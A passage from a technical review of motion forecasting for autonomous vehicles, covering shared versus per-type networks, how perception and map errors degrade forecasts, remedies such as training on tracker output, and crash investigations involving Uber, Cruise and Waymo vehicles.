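Forecasts for pedestrians have the smallest errors in Palo Alto, but pedestrians also cover the least ground. The pedestrian error of 0.63 m is 15% of the distance a person walks in three seconds, while the car error of 1.71 m is 6% of the distance a car covers in the same time at 10 m/s.

### One shared network or several

Sharing a network between agent types helped most where data were scarce. For cyclists in Palo Alto, the shared network's error was 26% lower than that of separate networks, while for cars the difference was 2%. The dataset has only about one cyclist for every fifty cars, so a separate cyclist network has few examples to learn from. A shared network can also learn from cars how junctions and queues affect any road user's speed. Most of the benefit for cyclists came from sharing the encoder, which alone brought the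 error down to 1.26 m (middle column).

The shared network used the single integrator for all agents, including cars, and was no less accurate. This is another reason to doubt that car-like equations account for much of Trajectron++'s accuracy, though those equations do rule out impossible paths.

The exception is pedestrians in Tokyo, whose forecast error is 22% higher in the shared network. Ivanovic and colleagues do not explain why. Cars supplied 82% of the data, so the shared weights may have suited them better. The Tokyo labels also came from a running perception system, so mistakes in agent type affect these figures. Those mistakes affect the middle design most, because it mixes the outputs for all types and trains them to match the same path.

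Separate models for each agent type may not need much data if each has little to learn. Rodrigues de Almeida and colleagues built a map for each type that stores the typical speeds and directions at each location, and used it to adjust a constant-velocity forecast towards those values. When only 10% of the workplace data was available for training, this method had a lower average error than the neural networks that gave a single forecast. A robot in a new building might start with such maps and switch to a network later.

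A wrong label can harm either design. With separate networks, a car labelled as a pedestrian goes through weights trained only on pedestrians. In one case from Ivanovic and colleagues, Trajectron++'s forecast for such a car spread out enough to change the ego vehicle's plan. A shared network receives the label as one input alongside the agent's speed. When Ivanovic and colleagues labelled every agent in a scene "pedestrian" with full certainty, their shared network forecast walking speeds for the cars too, although such a network could in principle learn to discount the label. For a car at 10 m/s, a walking-pace forecast falls 26 m short after three seconds.

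These single examples do not show which design does worse on average. The shared network looks like the better default because it helps with rare types, provided someone checks its pedestrian errors separately. It can also accept a probability for each type instead of a single label.

### Rare types

Scooter riders, wheelchair users and articulated vehicles are hard to forecast partly because datasets contain few examples of them. Even motorcycles, which are common on the road, supplied only about 500 agents in the Tokyo data. *Euro-PVI* notes that Lyft recorded its data along a fixed route of about 6 km with little dense city traffic. *A Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (2026) calls datasets a key bottleneck even for modelling how pedestrians and vehicles affect each other, and data on a wheelchair user meeting a lorry must be far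 scarcer. Training can give rare types more weight to compensate, but Rodrigues de Almeida and colleagues report that an earlier predictor trained this way had difficulty performing well on every type.

Benchmarks rarely reveal when a predictor does badly on some types of agent. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, 2021) lists 23 labelled object types in nuScenes and 15 in the first Argoverse, but each benchmark required forecasts for only one type, so a predictor could fail on every wheelchair user without any effect on its score.

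The standard motion equations fit wheelchairs and scooters badly. A car model imposes a minimum turning circle, but a wheelchair can turn on the spot. The single integrator allows sideways movement, which a wheelchair cannot make. A scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian but may travel at 25 km/h, covering 21 m in three seconds where a pedestrian covers 4 m, and can step off and walk at any moment.

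An articulated lorry needs another variable, the trailer's heading ψ:

ψ̇ = (v/L) · sin(φ − ψ)

When an articulated lorry turns steadily and its hitch follows a circle of radius R, the trailer's axle follows a smaller circle of radius √(R² − L²), where L is the distance from the hitch to the axle. With R = 15 m and L = 10 m, the smaller radius is 11.2 m, so the axle runs 3.8 m inside the hitch's path, where a cyclist may be waiting. A forecast with one position and one heading for the whole lorry leaves this out. If the detector instead reports the cab and the trailer as two agents, the unicycle equations don't require them to stay connected, so the forecast can show the cab turning left while the trailer carries straight on.

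## How much worse are forecasts when the inputs come from real perception?

In a widely used benchmark study from 2023, replacing curated tracks with the output of a real tracker cut a strong predictor's score by more than half. Much of that loss seems to have come from vehicles the tracker missed, because the predictor could not make forecasts for them. Forecasts for the vehicles the tracker found also got worse, but by less. Later work has recovered part of the lost accuracy by training predictors on imperfect inputs.

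### What goes wrong before the forecast

| Perception error | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Missed detection | No forecast if the agent is missing now, or a gap in its past motion if it was missing earlier |
| False detection | A forecast for an agent that does not exist, which can also distort the forecasts for its neighbours |
| Swapped or lost identity | A past that joins two agents' motion, or a new track with no past |
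| Noisy position or heading | Wrong speed and direction, with an error that grows over time |
| Wrong agent type | Motion typical of another type, such as walking pace for a car |
| Wrong or short-range map | A path along a lane that is not there, or no guidance beyond the map's edge |
| Delay | A forecast that starts where the agent used to be |

Errors in heading and identity, like position errors, grow over the forecast period. If a car drives straight at 10 m/s and the tracker's heading is off by 5°, a six-second forecast along that heading ends 5.2 m to the side of the car's actual position. If two cyclists ride 1 m apart and the tracker swaps them between frames half a second apart, each seems to move sideways at 2 m/s, and a constant-velocity forecast is 6 m off after three seconds.

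With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the same car appears 2 m behind its true position. Unlike noise, this error is always backwards along the car's path, so a system that timestamps each measurement can correct most of it.

Map errors often come from errors in the ego vehicle's estimate of its own position. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that forecasting with a surveyed map requires precise localisation. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) points out that angular errors shift distant parts of the map the most. A 1° error moves a lane 20 m away by 35 cm and a lane 100 m away by 1.7 m.

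These errors also tend to occur together. A parked van that hides a cyclist for a second can cause a missed detection, then a new track with no history, and perhaps the wrong agent type because only the rider's upper body is visible. Experiments that add one kind of error at a time don't test these combinations.

### Scoring forecasts when some agents are missing

Displacement errors cover only the agents that the system detected, so a system can improve its average by missing the difficult ones. *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (Peri, Luiten and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on nuScenes, where more than 60% of the cars are parked. A trivial method that ranked stationary cars first and forecast that they would not move had lower displacement error than all earlier systems, because the usual test scored only a fixed share of the cars.

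Peri and colleagues proposed a different score, the mean forecasting average precision, or mAPf. It counts a forecast as correct only if the agent's detected position is close to its true position now and the forecast position is also close at the end. Two ratios follow:

precision = correct forecasts / all forecasts

recall = correct forecasts / all real agents

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, traced by adding forecasts in order from most to least confident. mAPf is the mean of this value over several classes. Peri and colleagues used parked cars, cars moving in a straight line and all other moving cars as the classes, so that parked cars could not dominate the result.

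Suppose a detector finds six of the ten cars on a road and reports two that do not exist. Four of the six real cars it finds get a correct forecast. Precision is 4/8, or 50%, and recall is 4/10, or 40%. The average precision cannot exceed 0.4, however accurate the four correct forecasts are. By contrast, minADE uses only the six detected cars, so the four missed cars do not affect it.

### Real trackers in place of curated tracks

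Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) used a version of mAPf to test predictors on nuScenes with tracks from real perception systems in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*. A tracker assigns its own identity numbers, so they first had to match the tracked vehicles to the real ones. They used Hungarian matching, which pairs the two sets one to one with the smallest total distance, and allowed no pair more than 2 m apart. They counted a forecast as correct if its best candidate ended within 4 m of the true position. They scored only moving vehicles and averaged over cars, trucks and buses.

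The study fed the output of seven trackers to two predictors trained on curated data, LaPred and AgentFormer. LaPred takes lanes as lines, while AgentFormer takes the map as an image. The share of missed positions in the table is calculated from the error counts that Xu and colleagues report.

| Source of tracks | Real positions missed | Average position error | LaPred mAPf | LaPred minADE | AgentFormer mAPf |
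|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 0% | 0 m | 0.757 | 1.21 m | 0.343 |
| Curated positions, tracker's identities | 0% | 0 m | 0.730 | 1.35 m | 0.317 |
| Three lidar trackers | 49–61% | 0.24–0.32 m | 0.227–0.317 | 1.60–2.14 m | 0.089–0.112 |
| Four camera trackers | 65–69% | 0.47–0.64 m | 0.142–0.198 | 1.89–2.24 m | 0.042–0.069 |

With the best of these trackers, LaPred's mAPf fell by 58%, from 0.757 to 0.317, while its minADE for the vehicles the tracker found rose by 38%. The tracker missed about half of all real positions, so missed vehicles probably explain much of the fall in mAPf. Their effect can't be separated exactly from that of worse forecasts, because the vehicles a tracker misses may also be harder to forecast.

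LaPred's mAPf was 60% higher with the best lidar tracker than with the best camera tracker, although some of the displacement errors and miss rates fit Xu and colleagues' description of lidar's advantage for forecasting as marginal. Lidar trackers placed distant vehicles much more precisely than camera trackers did, but were nearly as poor at detecting them.

Xu and colleagues also added each kind of error separately to curated tracks. They shifted past positions by up to 2 m, deleted some, inserted false ones and swapped the identities of nearby vehicles. Shifted positions did the most harm, and identity swaps did less. This is consistent with the table, where using a real tracker's identities with true positions raised LaPred's error by only 0.027. The experiment did not include vehicles that are missing at the moment of the forecast, the error that does the most obvious damage.

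The trackers in the study date from 2020 to 2023. A better tracker would miss fewer vehicles, so the scores are out of date. The method still applies, and few forecasting papers count missing agents even now.

### When a track starts again

Identity errors can ruin the forecast for the affected agent even when their average effect is small. In *HiMAP*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case by removing all identities from Argoverse 2, so that a predictor could no longer link an agent's current state to its past. QCNet's minFDE rose from 1.29 m to 3.23 m and its miss rate from 16% to 52%. The error of DeMo, the predecessor of DeMo++, rose from 1.17 m to 3.16 m.

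Part of this loss of accuracy came from input unlike the training data. After further training with past tracks randomly hidden, QCNet's error fell to 1.49 m. The team's own predictor, HiMAP, reduced the error to 1.33 m by reconstructing the missing past. For each earlier moment, HiMAP records which lane segments had agents nearby, but not which agents they were. It then starts from an agent's current state and works backwards through these records to estimate where that agent came from. The lanes help because a car leaving a junction could have entered it from only a few places.

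After a track restarts, QCNet needs 1.3 to 1.4 seconds of new history before it becomes more accurate than HiMAP. An average vehicle in the data travels 10.7 m in that time, and a fast one more than 30 m. A system could use HiMAP's forecast for the first second or so and then switch to QCNet. However, this test still used curated positions, so it is unclear how well the reconstruction would work with noisy or missing detections.

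### Missing maps and estimated maps

In separate tests, Xu and colleagues kept the curated tracks and changed only the map. They either emptied it or replaced it with an online map, which the vehicle estimates from its own sensors. LaPred used online maps from MapTR, and AgentFormer used online maps from SimpleBEV. The table gives mAPf.

| Map | LaPred | AgentFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 0.760 | 0.388 |
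| Empty | 0.239 | 0.057 |
| Empty, after retraining | 0.460 | 0.289 |
| Online | 0.302 | 0.034 |
| Online, after retraining | 0.499 | 0.361 |

The fall from 0.760 to 0.239 when LaPred was given an empty map overstates the map's contribution, because LaPred had never received an empty map in training. Retraining it without a map raised the result to 0.460, and the remaining gap of 0.300 is a better estimate. AgentFormer did worse with an unfamiliar online map than with none, presumably because it processed the new lines incorrectly.

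Xu and colleagues conclude that online maps cannot yet replace surveyed ones. Their results support this more strongly for LaPred, which regained only 66% of its original score, than for AgentFormer, which regained 93%. One likely cause of the shortfall is that online maps cover a much smaller area around the ego vehicle. If the map ends 30 m ahead, a car at that edge driving away at 10 m/s will spend the whole forecast in unmapped space.

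Another cause is that LaPred was retrained on much better online maps than it received in the test. MapTR, which produced these maps, scored 94.7 out of 100 on the scenes used to train it but 62.8 on new ones.

Later experiments are more favourable to online maps. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared four online mappers in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*. The miss rate of one predictor, HiVT, stayed between 9% and 10% whichever mapper it used, while that of another, DenseTNT, ranged from 17% to 43%. Both did best with the mapper that estimates lane centrelines, which is plausible because a centreline directly describes where cars drive.

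According to *Using Language and Road Manuals to Inform Map Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), DenseTNT even did better with that mapper than with the surveyed map. In those experiments each version of DenseTNT trained on the kind of map it would be tested with. The forecasts also covered only three seconds, so the short range of an online map mattered less than in a six-second forecast. And the vehicles' past tracks were still annotated by hand. The result shows that an online map can be good enough for short forecasts, but it is not a test of a complete perception system. (Some of these predictors also receive an estimate of how uncertain the map is, which *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024) found could improve accuracy by up to 15%.)

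### How current predictors cope with noise

The predictors in the 2023 study are several generations old. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) tested five newer ones, including QCNet, DeMo and DeMo++, by adding two kinds of random error to the curated tracks of Argoverse 2.

Sensor noise applies to agents that the ego vehicle can detect itself. Its standard deviation grows with distance d:

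σ = 0.001 · d

At 50 m, this gives errors of about 5 cm in position, 0.05 m/s in speed and 0.05 radians (3°) in heading. The vehicle always detects an unobstructed agent within 90 m and never detects one beyond 140 m.

For hidden or distant agents, the ego vehicle relies on positions that other vehicles or roadside equipment send over a vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio link. The sender reports where an agent is relative to itself, so any error in the sender's own location carries over to the agent's reported position. The tests used standard deviations of up to 2 m for this error, and up to 5 m in an extreme case.

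The table shows the results for DeMo++ with six candidates. Every row except the first includes sensor noise.

| Error in relayed positions | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise of any kind | 0.61 m | 1.12 m | 12% |
| 0 m | 0.86 m | 1.39 m | 16% |
| 0.5 m | 1.33 m | 1.88 m | 23% |
| 1 m | 1.82 m | 2.52 m | 28% |
| 2 m | 2.46 m | 3.40 m | 33% |

Salehi and colleagues describe all five predictors as relatively robust to sensor noise. The added error is small in absolute terms, at 25 cm for DeMo++, but that is a 41% increase in its average error. The five predictors' errors grew much more with relayed positions, to as much as six times their original size. Predictors that rank higher on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard tended to be less sensitive.

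A few inaccurate positions can make forecasts much worse. Even when the ego vehicle's own sensors had observed an agent for more than 90% of its past, relayed positions with a 2 m error raised DeMo++'s minADE by about 52%.

A longer sensor range made little difference. *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of DeMo++ alone, in which the vehicle detected every unobstructed agent within 110 m and some up to 200 m away. With a 2 m error in relayed positions, minADE was 2.37 m, compared with 2.46 m in the later study. Perhaps most relayed agents were hidden behind other vehicles, where extra range does not help.

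### Filtering or retraining

Salehi and colleagues then compared two remedies on DeMo++ and on Forecast-MAE, the most sensitive of the five models. One was a Kalman filter, which smooths a track by combining each new measurement with the position a simple motion model predicts. The other was retraining on tracks with added noise, using relayed errors of 0.1 to 2 m.

| Remedy and predictor | Growth in error at 2 m noise | Growth in error at 5 m noise |
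|---|---|---|
| Filter, DeMo++ | about 2.5 times | about 3 times |
| Filter, Forecast-MAE | about 4 times | about 8 times |
| Retraining, either predictor | at most about 1.2 times | at most about 1.5 times |

Retraining clearly worked better than filtering here, and it held up at noise levels beyond those in the training data. But the filter's settings assumed position errors of 0.3 m throughout, so at 2 m or 5 m of noise it would give each measurement far too much weight. A filter that adjusted to the actual noise level might have done better.

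The noise may also be unusually easy to learn to remove, because the model adds random errors that are independent from one moment to the next. With a 2 m error, a parked car appears to jump by about 2.8 m along each axis every tenth of a second. A network can average out these jumps. For example, a straight line fitted through 50 such positions places a steadily moving car to within about 0.6 m. In practice, errors in satellite positioning usually change slowly, so a whole track may sit 2 m to one side for several seconds, and averaging over those seconds would not reveal the shift.

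Salehi and colleagues also assumed perfect radio links, so no messages are delayed or lost. Their noise model leaves out false detections, swapped identities, wrong agent types and map errors. It has no missing agents either, because the predictor still receives data by radio about agents that the sensors cannot detect. The factor of 1.5 therefore applies to noisy positions, not to perception errors in general.

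### Training on a tracker's own mistakes

A more direct approach is to train the predictor on the tracks that it will receive in use. Let x̃ be a track from the perception system, c the scene context and y the path that the agent really took. Training then minimises:

error(f(x̃, c), y)

The input contains the tracker's mistakes but the target does not, so the predictor can learn to compensate.

Xu and colleagues retrained LaPred on a lidar tracker's output, which raised mAPf only slightly, from 0.317 to 0.339. Retraining on one camera system's tracks cut average displacement error by a quarter but raised mAPf by only 0.018. This would be expected if missing vehicles were limiting mAPf, since no predictor can learn to forecast a vehicle that is absent from its input. Randomly shifting past positions in curated tracks changed mAPf by less than 0.01 in either direction.

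A year later the same approach worked far better. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2024), in *Valeo4Cast*, entered a system of separate modules in the Argoverse 2 challenge for forecasting from raw sensor data. They built it as follows:

1. A lidar detector finds the objects in each frame, and a simple tracker links them by how much their boxes overlap.
2. A predictor called MTR trains first on curated tracks.
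3. The detector and tracker process the training recordings. The team matches each resulting track to the real agent whose past positions are closest.
4. MTR trains further on these pairs, with the tracker's version as input and the real agent's future as the target.
5. A final step replaces the least probable candidate with one in which the agent stays still, because MTR had learned mostly from moving agents.

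The further training in step 4 raised mAPf from 0.433 to 0.630 and reduced the average error from 1.97 m to 0.60 m. For agents that did not move in a straight line, mAPf doubled from 0.336 to 0.675. The stationary candidate contributed 0.084 to the final score but barely changed the average error.

Several differences may explain why Valeo4Cast gained so much more than LaPred. It kept every detection, however uncertain, and allowed several tracks to match the same real agent, so fewer agents were missed and the predictor had more training examples. The challenge also scored forecasts only within 50 m of the ego vehicle, where detection is easier. Many of the challenge's 26 object classes had been less common in MTR's earlier training data, so some of the gain probably came from learning new kinds of motion. The system still received a surveyed map.

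Training on one tracker's output has a drawback, which is that the predictor may learn the quirks of that tracker. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, compared it with simulated noise for pedestrians. They modelled an error n that persists from one moment to the next:

nₜ₊₁ = nₜ − θ·nₜ·Δt + σ·√Δt·ξₜ

Here ξ is fresh random noise, σ sets its size, and θ sets how quickly an old error fades. With θ = 0.15, most of each error carries over to the next step, much as a real tracker drifts away from a person and gradually returns.

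The table gives minADE over 20 candidates on a street video from Oxford, with a real tracker supplying the input in every test.

| Training data | MART | VISTA | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated tracks | 0.81 m | 1.57 m | 0.91 m |
| Curated tracks, with a Kalman filter in the test | 0.76 m | 0.69 m | 0.76 m |
| The tracker's own output | 0.68 m | 0.91 m | 0.72 m |
| Curated tracks with independent noise | 0.60 m | 0.92 m | 0.70 m |
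| Curated tracks with persistent noise | 0.58 m | 0.64 m | 0.60 m |

Persistent noise gave the lowest error for all three predictors. Its advantage over independent noise was 2 cm for MART but 28 cm for VISTA, so the form of the noise matters more for some designs than for others. Training the predictors to also match forecasts made from clean tracks reduced the errors further, to between 0.51 m and 0.56 m.

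Surprisingly, training on simulated noise worked better than training on the tracker's real mistakes, possibly because a single video contains few tracks, while a simulation can add new noise to each track on every training pass. With a dataset as large as Argoverse 2, the real mistakes might work better. The simulation also leaves out missing positions and completed identity swaps, so combining the two methods could help. More data that pairs noisy tracks with true paths would also help. *EgoTraj-Bench* (2025) provides such pairs, using tracks from a moving, first-person camera and true paths that people have checked.

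### One network or separate modules?

Training perception and forecasting together, known as end-to-end training, may also help with perception errors. Forecast errors during training then adjust the detector as well as the forecaster. The forecaster can receive richer information than a list of positions, and it learns from imperfect inputs from the start.

Xu and colleagues compared two such systems, ViP3D and UniAD, with LaPred. They ran LaPred on each system's tracks without retraining it, and allowed six candidate trajectories.

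| Tracks from | Forecasts from | mAPf | minADE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViP3D | ViP3D | 0.034 | 3.54 m | 43% |
| ViP3D | LaPred | 0.113 | 2.37 m | 22% |
| UniAD | UniAD | 0.117 | 1.84 m | 23% |
| UniAD | LaPred | 0.143 | 2.50 m | 24% |

LaPred was clearly better than ViP3D. It had a higher mAPf than UniAD but also a higher displacement error. LaPred appears to have kept its surveyed map, while UniAD had to estimate one from its cameras.

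The two end-to-end systems barely used their maps. Emptying the map lowered ViP3D's mAPf from 0.034 to 0.033 and UniAD's from 0.117 to 0.112. After retraining without a map, both scored at least as well as before. Relying so little on the map could make them less vulnerable to map errors, but it also leaves them without most of the benefit that LaPred got from lanes.

Valeo4Cast strengthened the case for separate modules. It won the 2024 challenge with an mAPf of 0.638 on the test data, compared with 0.505 for the runner-up, even though the runner-up had better detection and tracking scores. The further training exposed the modular system to real perception errors, one of the main benefits of end-to-end training, without changing the detector.

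By 2026, researchers had not settled whether to use modular or end-to-end systems. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which describes a successor to ViP3D that adds lidar, reports no broad agreement on how to design end-to-end systems. It also argues that modular systems have no practical way to stop errors accumulating from stage to stage while still running in real time. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) says modules have practical advantages because engineers can find faults more easily and improve or replace each part separately.

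The matched comparisons from 2023 and 2024 favour separate modules for forecasting, but they tested early end-to-end systems, and newer ones may well have closed the gap. A fair test today would give both designs the same recordings, training data and maps, and count the agents each one misses. Until someone publishes such a test, separate modules with a predictor trained on real tracks seem the better-supported choice for forecast accuracy.

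## Which crashes followed from a wrong forecast of another road user?

Official documents link five events on US roads between 2018 and 2025 to wrong forecasts. The first killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Of the other four, one caused minor injuries and three caused none. Investigators published the software's moment-to-moment predictions only for the Tempe crash, so that crash shows most clearly how a perception error can lead to a forecasting error and then a collision.

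### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test vehicle, a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, hit a 49-year-old woman at night as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road, more than 100 m from the nearest marked crossing. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB built a timeline from data that Uber supplied.

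The software detected the woman when she was about 107 m ahead and tracked her until the crash. The table lists each change in the agent type the software assigned to her and in the path it forecast for her.

| Seconds before impact | SUV's speed | Agent type | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stays still |
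| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Travels along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Travels along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Travels along the SUV's own lane |

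The woman was walking across the road from the SUV's left to its right. The software never forecast that she would cross.

### Three rules behind the forecasts

Uber's predictor assigned most objects a goal based on their type and position. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was to follow that lane. The predictor combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to produce several possible paths. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes three rules that made this method fail.

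The predictor discarded an object's tracking history whenever its type changed. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the system had followed the woman for three seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 4.2 m in that time, which is plenty to show a direction. But the type had just changed to bicycle, so the predictor treated her as a new object and forecast that she would stay still. A tenth of a second later, the new history covered only 14 cm of movement at walking pace, which is easily lost in measurement noise. The predictor then used its goal for bicycles and forecast that she would travel along the lane.

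The software assigned no goal to objects of type "other" and treated them as obstacles only if they were already in the SUV's path. It predicted that they would stay where they were. This prediction mattered most 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was partly in the SUV's lane and the software planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking to the right, so the planned path led towards where she was about to be. The plan stopped being feasible 0.3 seconds later.

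The third rule gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. The predictor could still use such a pedestrian's observed velocity to forecast a path across the road, but only if the system kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman as one.

The first rule was probably the most harmful. If the predictor had kept her past positions, even a constant-velocity forecast, which needs no agent type, would probably have shown her entering the SUV's lane well before she reached it. Agent types also switch in recorded driving data, so a predictor that discards an agent's past at each switch will often have few positions to base a forecast on.

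### Too late to stop

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To stop from speed v at constant deceleration a, a car needs a distance of:

d = v²/(2a)

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². At 43 mph (19.2 m/s), the SUV needed 19.2²/(2 × 7), or about 26 m, to stop. Judging by the recorded speeds, only about 22 m remained.

A second limit made this worse. Deceleration could increase by no more than 5 m/s³, so the SUV needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration and about 39 m to stop. Even if the software had braked immediately, the SUV would have hit the woman at about 34 mph had she been in the same place.

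The tyres had enough grip for harder braking. Police estimated that the SUV could decelerate at 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 20 m. That is just within the space available, but the actual distance would be longer because brakes take a moment to reach full force.

With an earlier correct forecast, the SUV could have stopped without braking harder than Uber's limits allowed. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was about 48 m from the collision point and needed about 42 m to stop within both limits. At that moment, the software was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

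The SUV did not brake for her during the next second because Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for any emergency that required braking beyond the system's limits. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and gave the person in the driver's seat time to take over. The system sounded no alarm when the delay began. The SUV covered about 19 m during this second, slowing slightly only because it was approaching a planned turn.

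The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, but the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

### The operator and the official cause

Uber relied mainly on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the SUV shows that she looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after it.

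Police later placed an officer with a bicycle at the site under the same lighting. Another officer, driving the SUV at 5 mph, could see the first officer from 194 m away. The driver knew what to look for, but seeing her from even half that distance would have given an attentive operator more than four seconds to react at the SUV's speed before the crash. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

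The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB addressed the wrong forecasts in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risks from its system's known limitations.

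Uber could have foreseen this limitation. Its predictor's goals left out people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, but its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met people crossing this way, and its operator training included such encounters.

The SUV also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated what they would have done for 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. Automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 of the variations, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the SUV was travelling at about the top speed at which Volvo's system was designed to handle pedestrians. Still, the results suggest that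 an independent braking system could have compensated for much of the predictor's error.

### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with these changes:

- The predictor keeps an object's earlier positions when its type changes.
- It treats crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crossing.
- The software no longer delays braking in an emergency, and it brakes hard even if it can only reduce the force of a crash.
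- Braking can build up four times as fast, at 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stay on.

Uber then ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. According to NTSB, the company reported that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at a distance of 88 m. It forecast that she would cross and started braking more than four seconds before impact. From there, a deceleration of less than 3 m/s² would have been enough to stop.

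This result does not show how much the new prediction rules contributed, because the September version included other changes. That version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian early on, so the simulation hardly tested whether the predictor could now handle an agent whose type keeps changing, which was the problem in Tempe. Uber reported that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

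### A bus that bent in the middle

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph (The Robot Report). The collision caused moderate damage and no injuries (Claims Journal, 2023).

Cruise explained the crash in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a type of report that companies file to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, of a safety defect. As the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, Cruise's software detected its front and rear sections. The bus then moved into the car's lane, and the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software still predicted that the hidden front section was moving forward and would pull the rear section with it, so the car began braking too late.

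If a bus slows at 2 m/s², a forecast that it will keep its speed places it 4 m too far ahead after two seconds and 9 m too far ahead after three.

Cruise's software correctly treated the two sections of the bus as moving together, but it gave more weight to the expected motion of the front section, which it could not see, than to the slowing of the rear section directly ahead. A predictor that worked from the rear section to the front would have inferred that the front was slowing too.

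Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023 and updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash. It said the same situation would not cause another collision, but did not describe what it had changed. The field for the cause of the defect contains only "NR" (not reported).

### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, straight along a central turning lane. The pickup was angled partly into the next lane, where the Waymo cars were approaching from behind. Both cars were empty, and the collisions caused minor damage and no injuries.

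Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the crashes to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup it was towing, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) adds that the pickup's wheels farthest from the tow truck were turned to one side. This kept the pickup at an angle to the tow truck.

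The equation for an articulated lorry shows why this is unusual. An ordinary trailer turns towards the direction of the vehicle pulling it, so at 10 m/s, with 4 m between hitch and axle, an angle of 20° shrinks to about 7° in 0.4 seconds. If the trailer's wheels are steered by an angle δ, the equation becomes:

ψ̇ = v/(L cos δ) · sin(φ − ψ − δ)

Now the trailer stops turning when φ − ψ = δ, so it stays at an angle to the vehicle in front. With δ = 20°, its axle stays 1.4 m to one side.

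Waymo has not published the path its software predicted, but its description fits two possible errors. The predictor may have treated the pickup as an ordinary trailer and kept predicting that it would swing back out of the lane, or it may have treated the pickup as a separate vehicle and forecast motion in the direction the pickup was facing.

The second collision shows a risk that is greater for automated fleets than for human drivers. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one mishandles a situation, the next will probably mishandle it too. Waymo's affected software dated back to March 2022, and its cars had driven millions of miles without a reported crash of this kind, but the second crash came within minutes of the first.

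Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. It described the fix only as new software.

### A driver in the wrong lane

An earlier Cruise crash is relevant to how predictors use lane maps. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco when a car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), its software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other driver instead left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the back of the stationary Cruise car. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries.

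The forecast followed the lane markings, but the other car's speed was evidence against a right turn. With the tyre grip assumed in the bent-road tests, a car can take a bend with a 12 m radius at no more than 9 m/s (20 mph), so the driver would have had to halve the car's speed before turning. Cruise does not state how its software weighed the speed against the markings.

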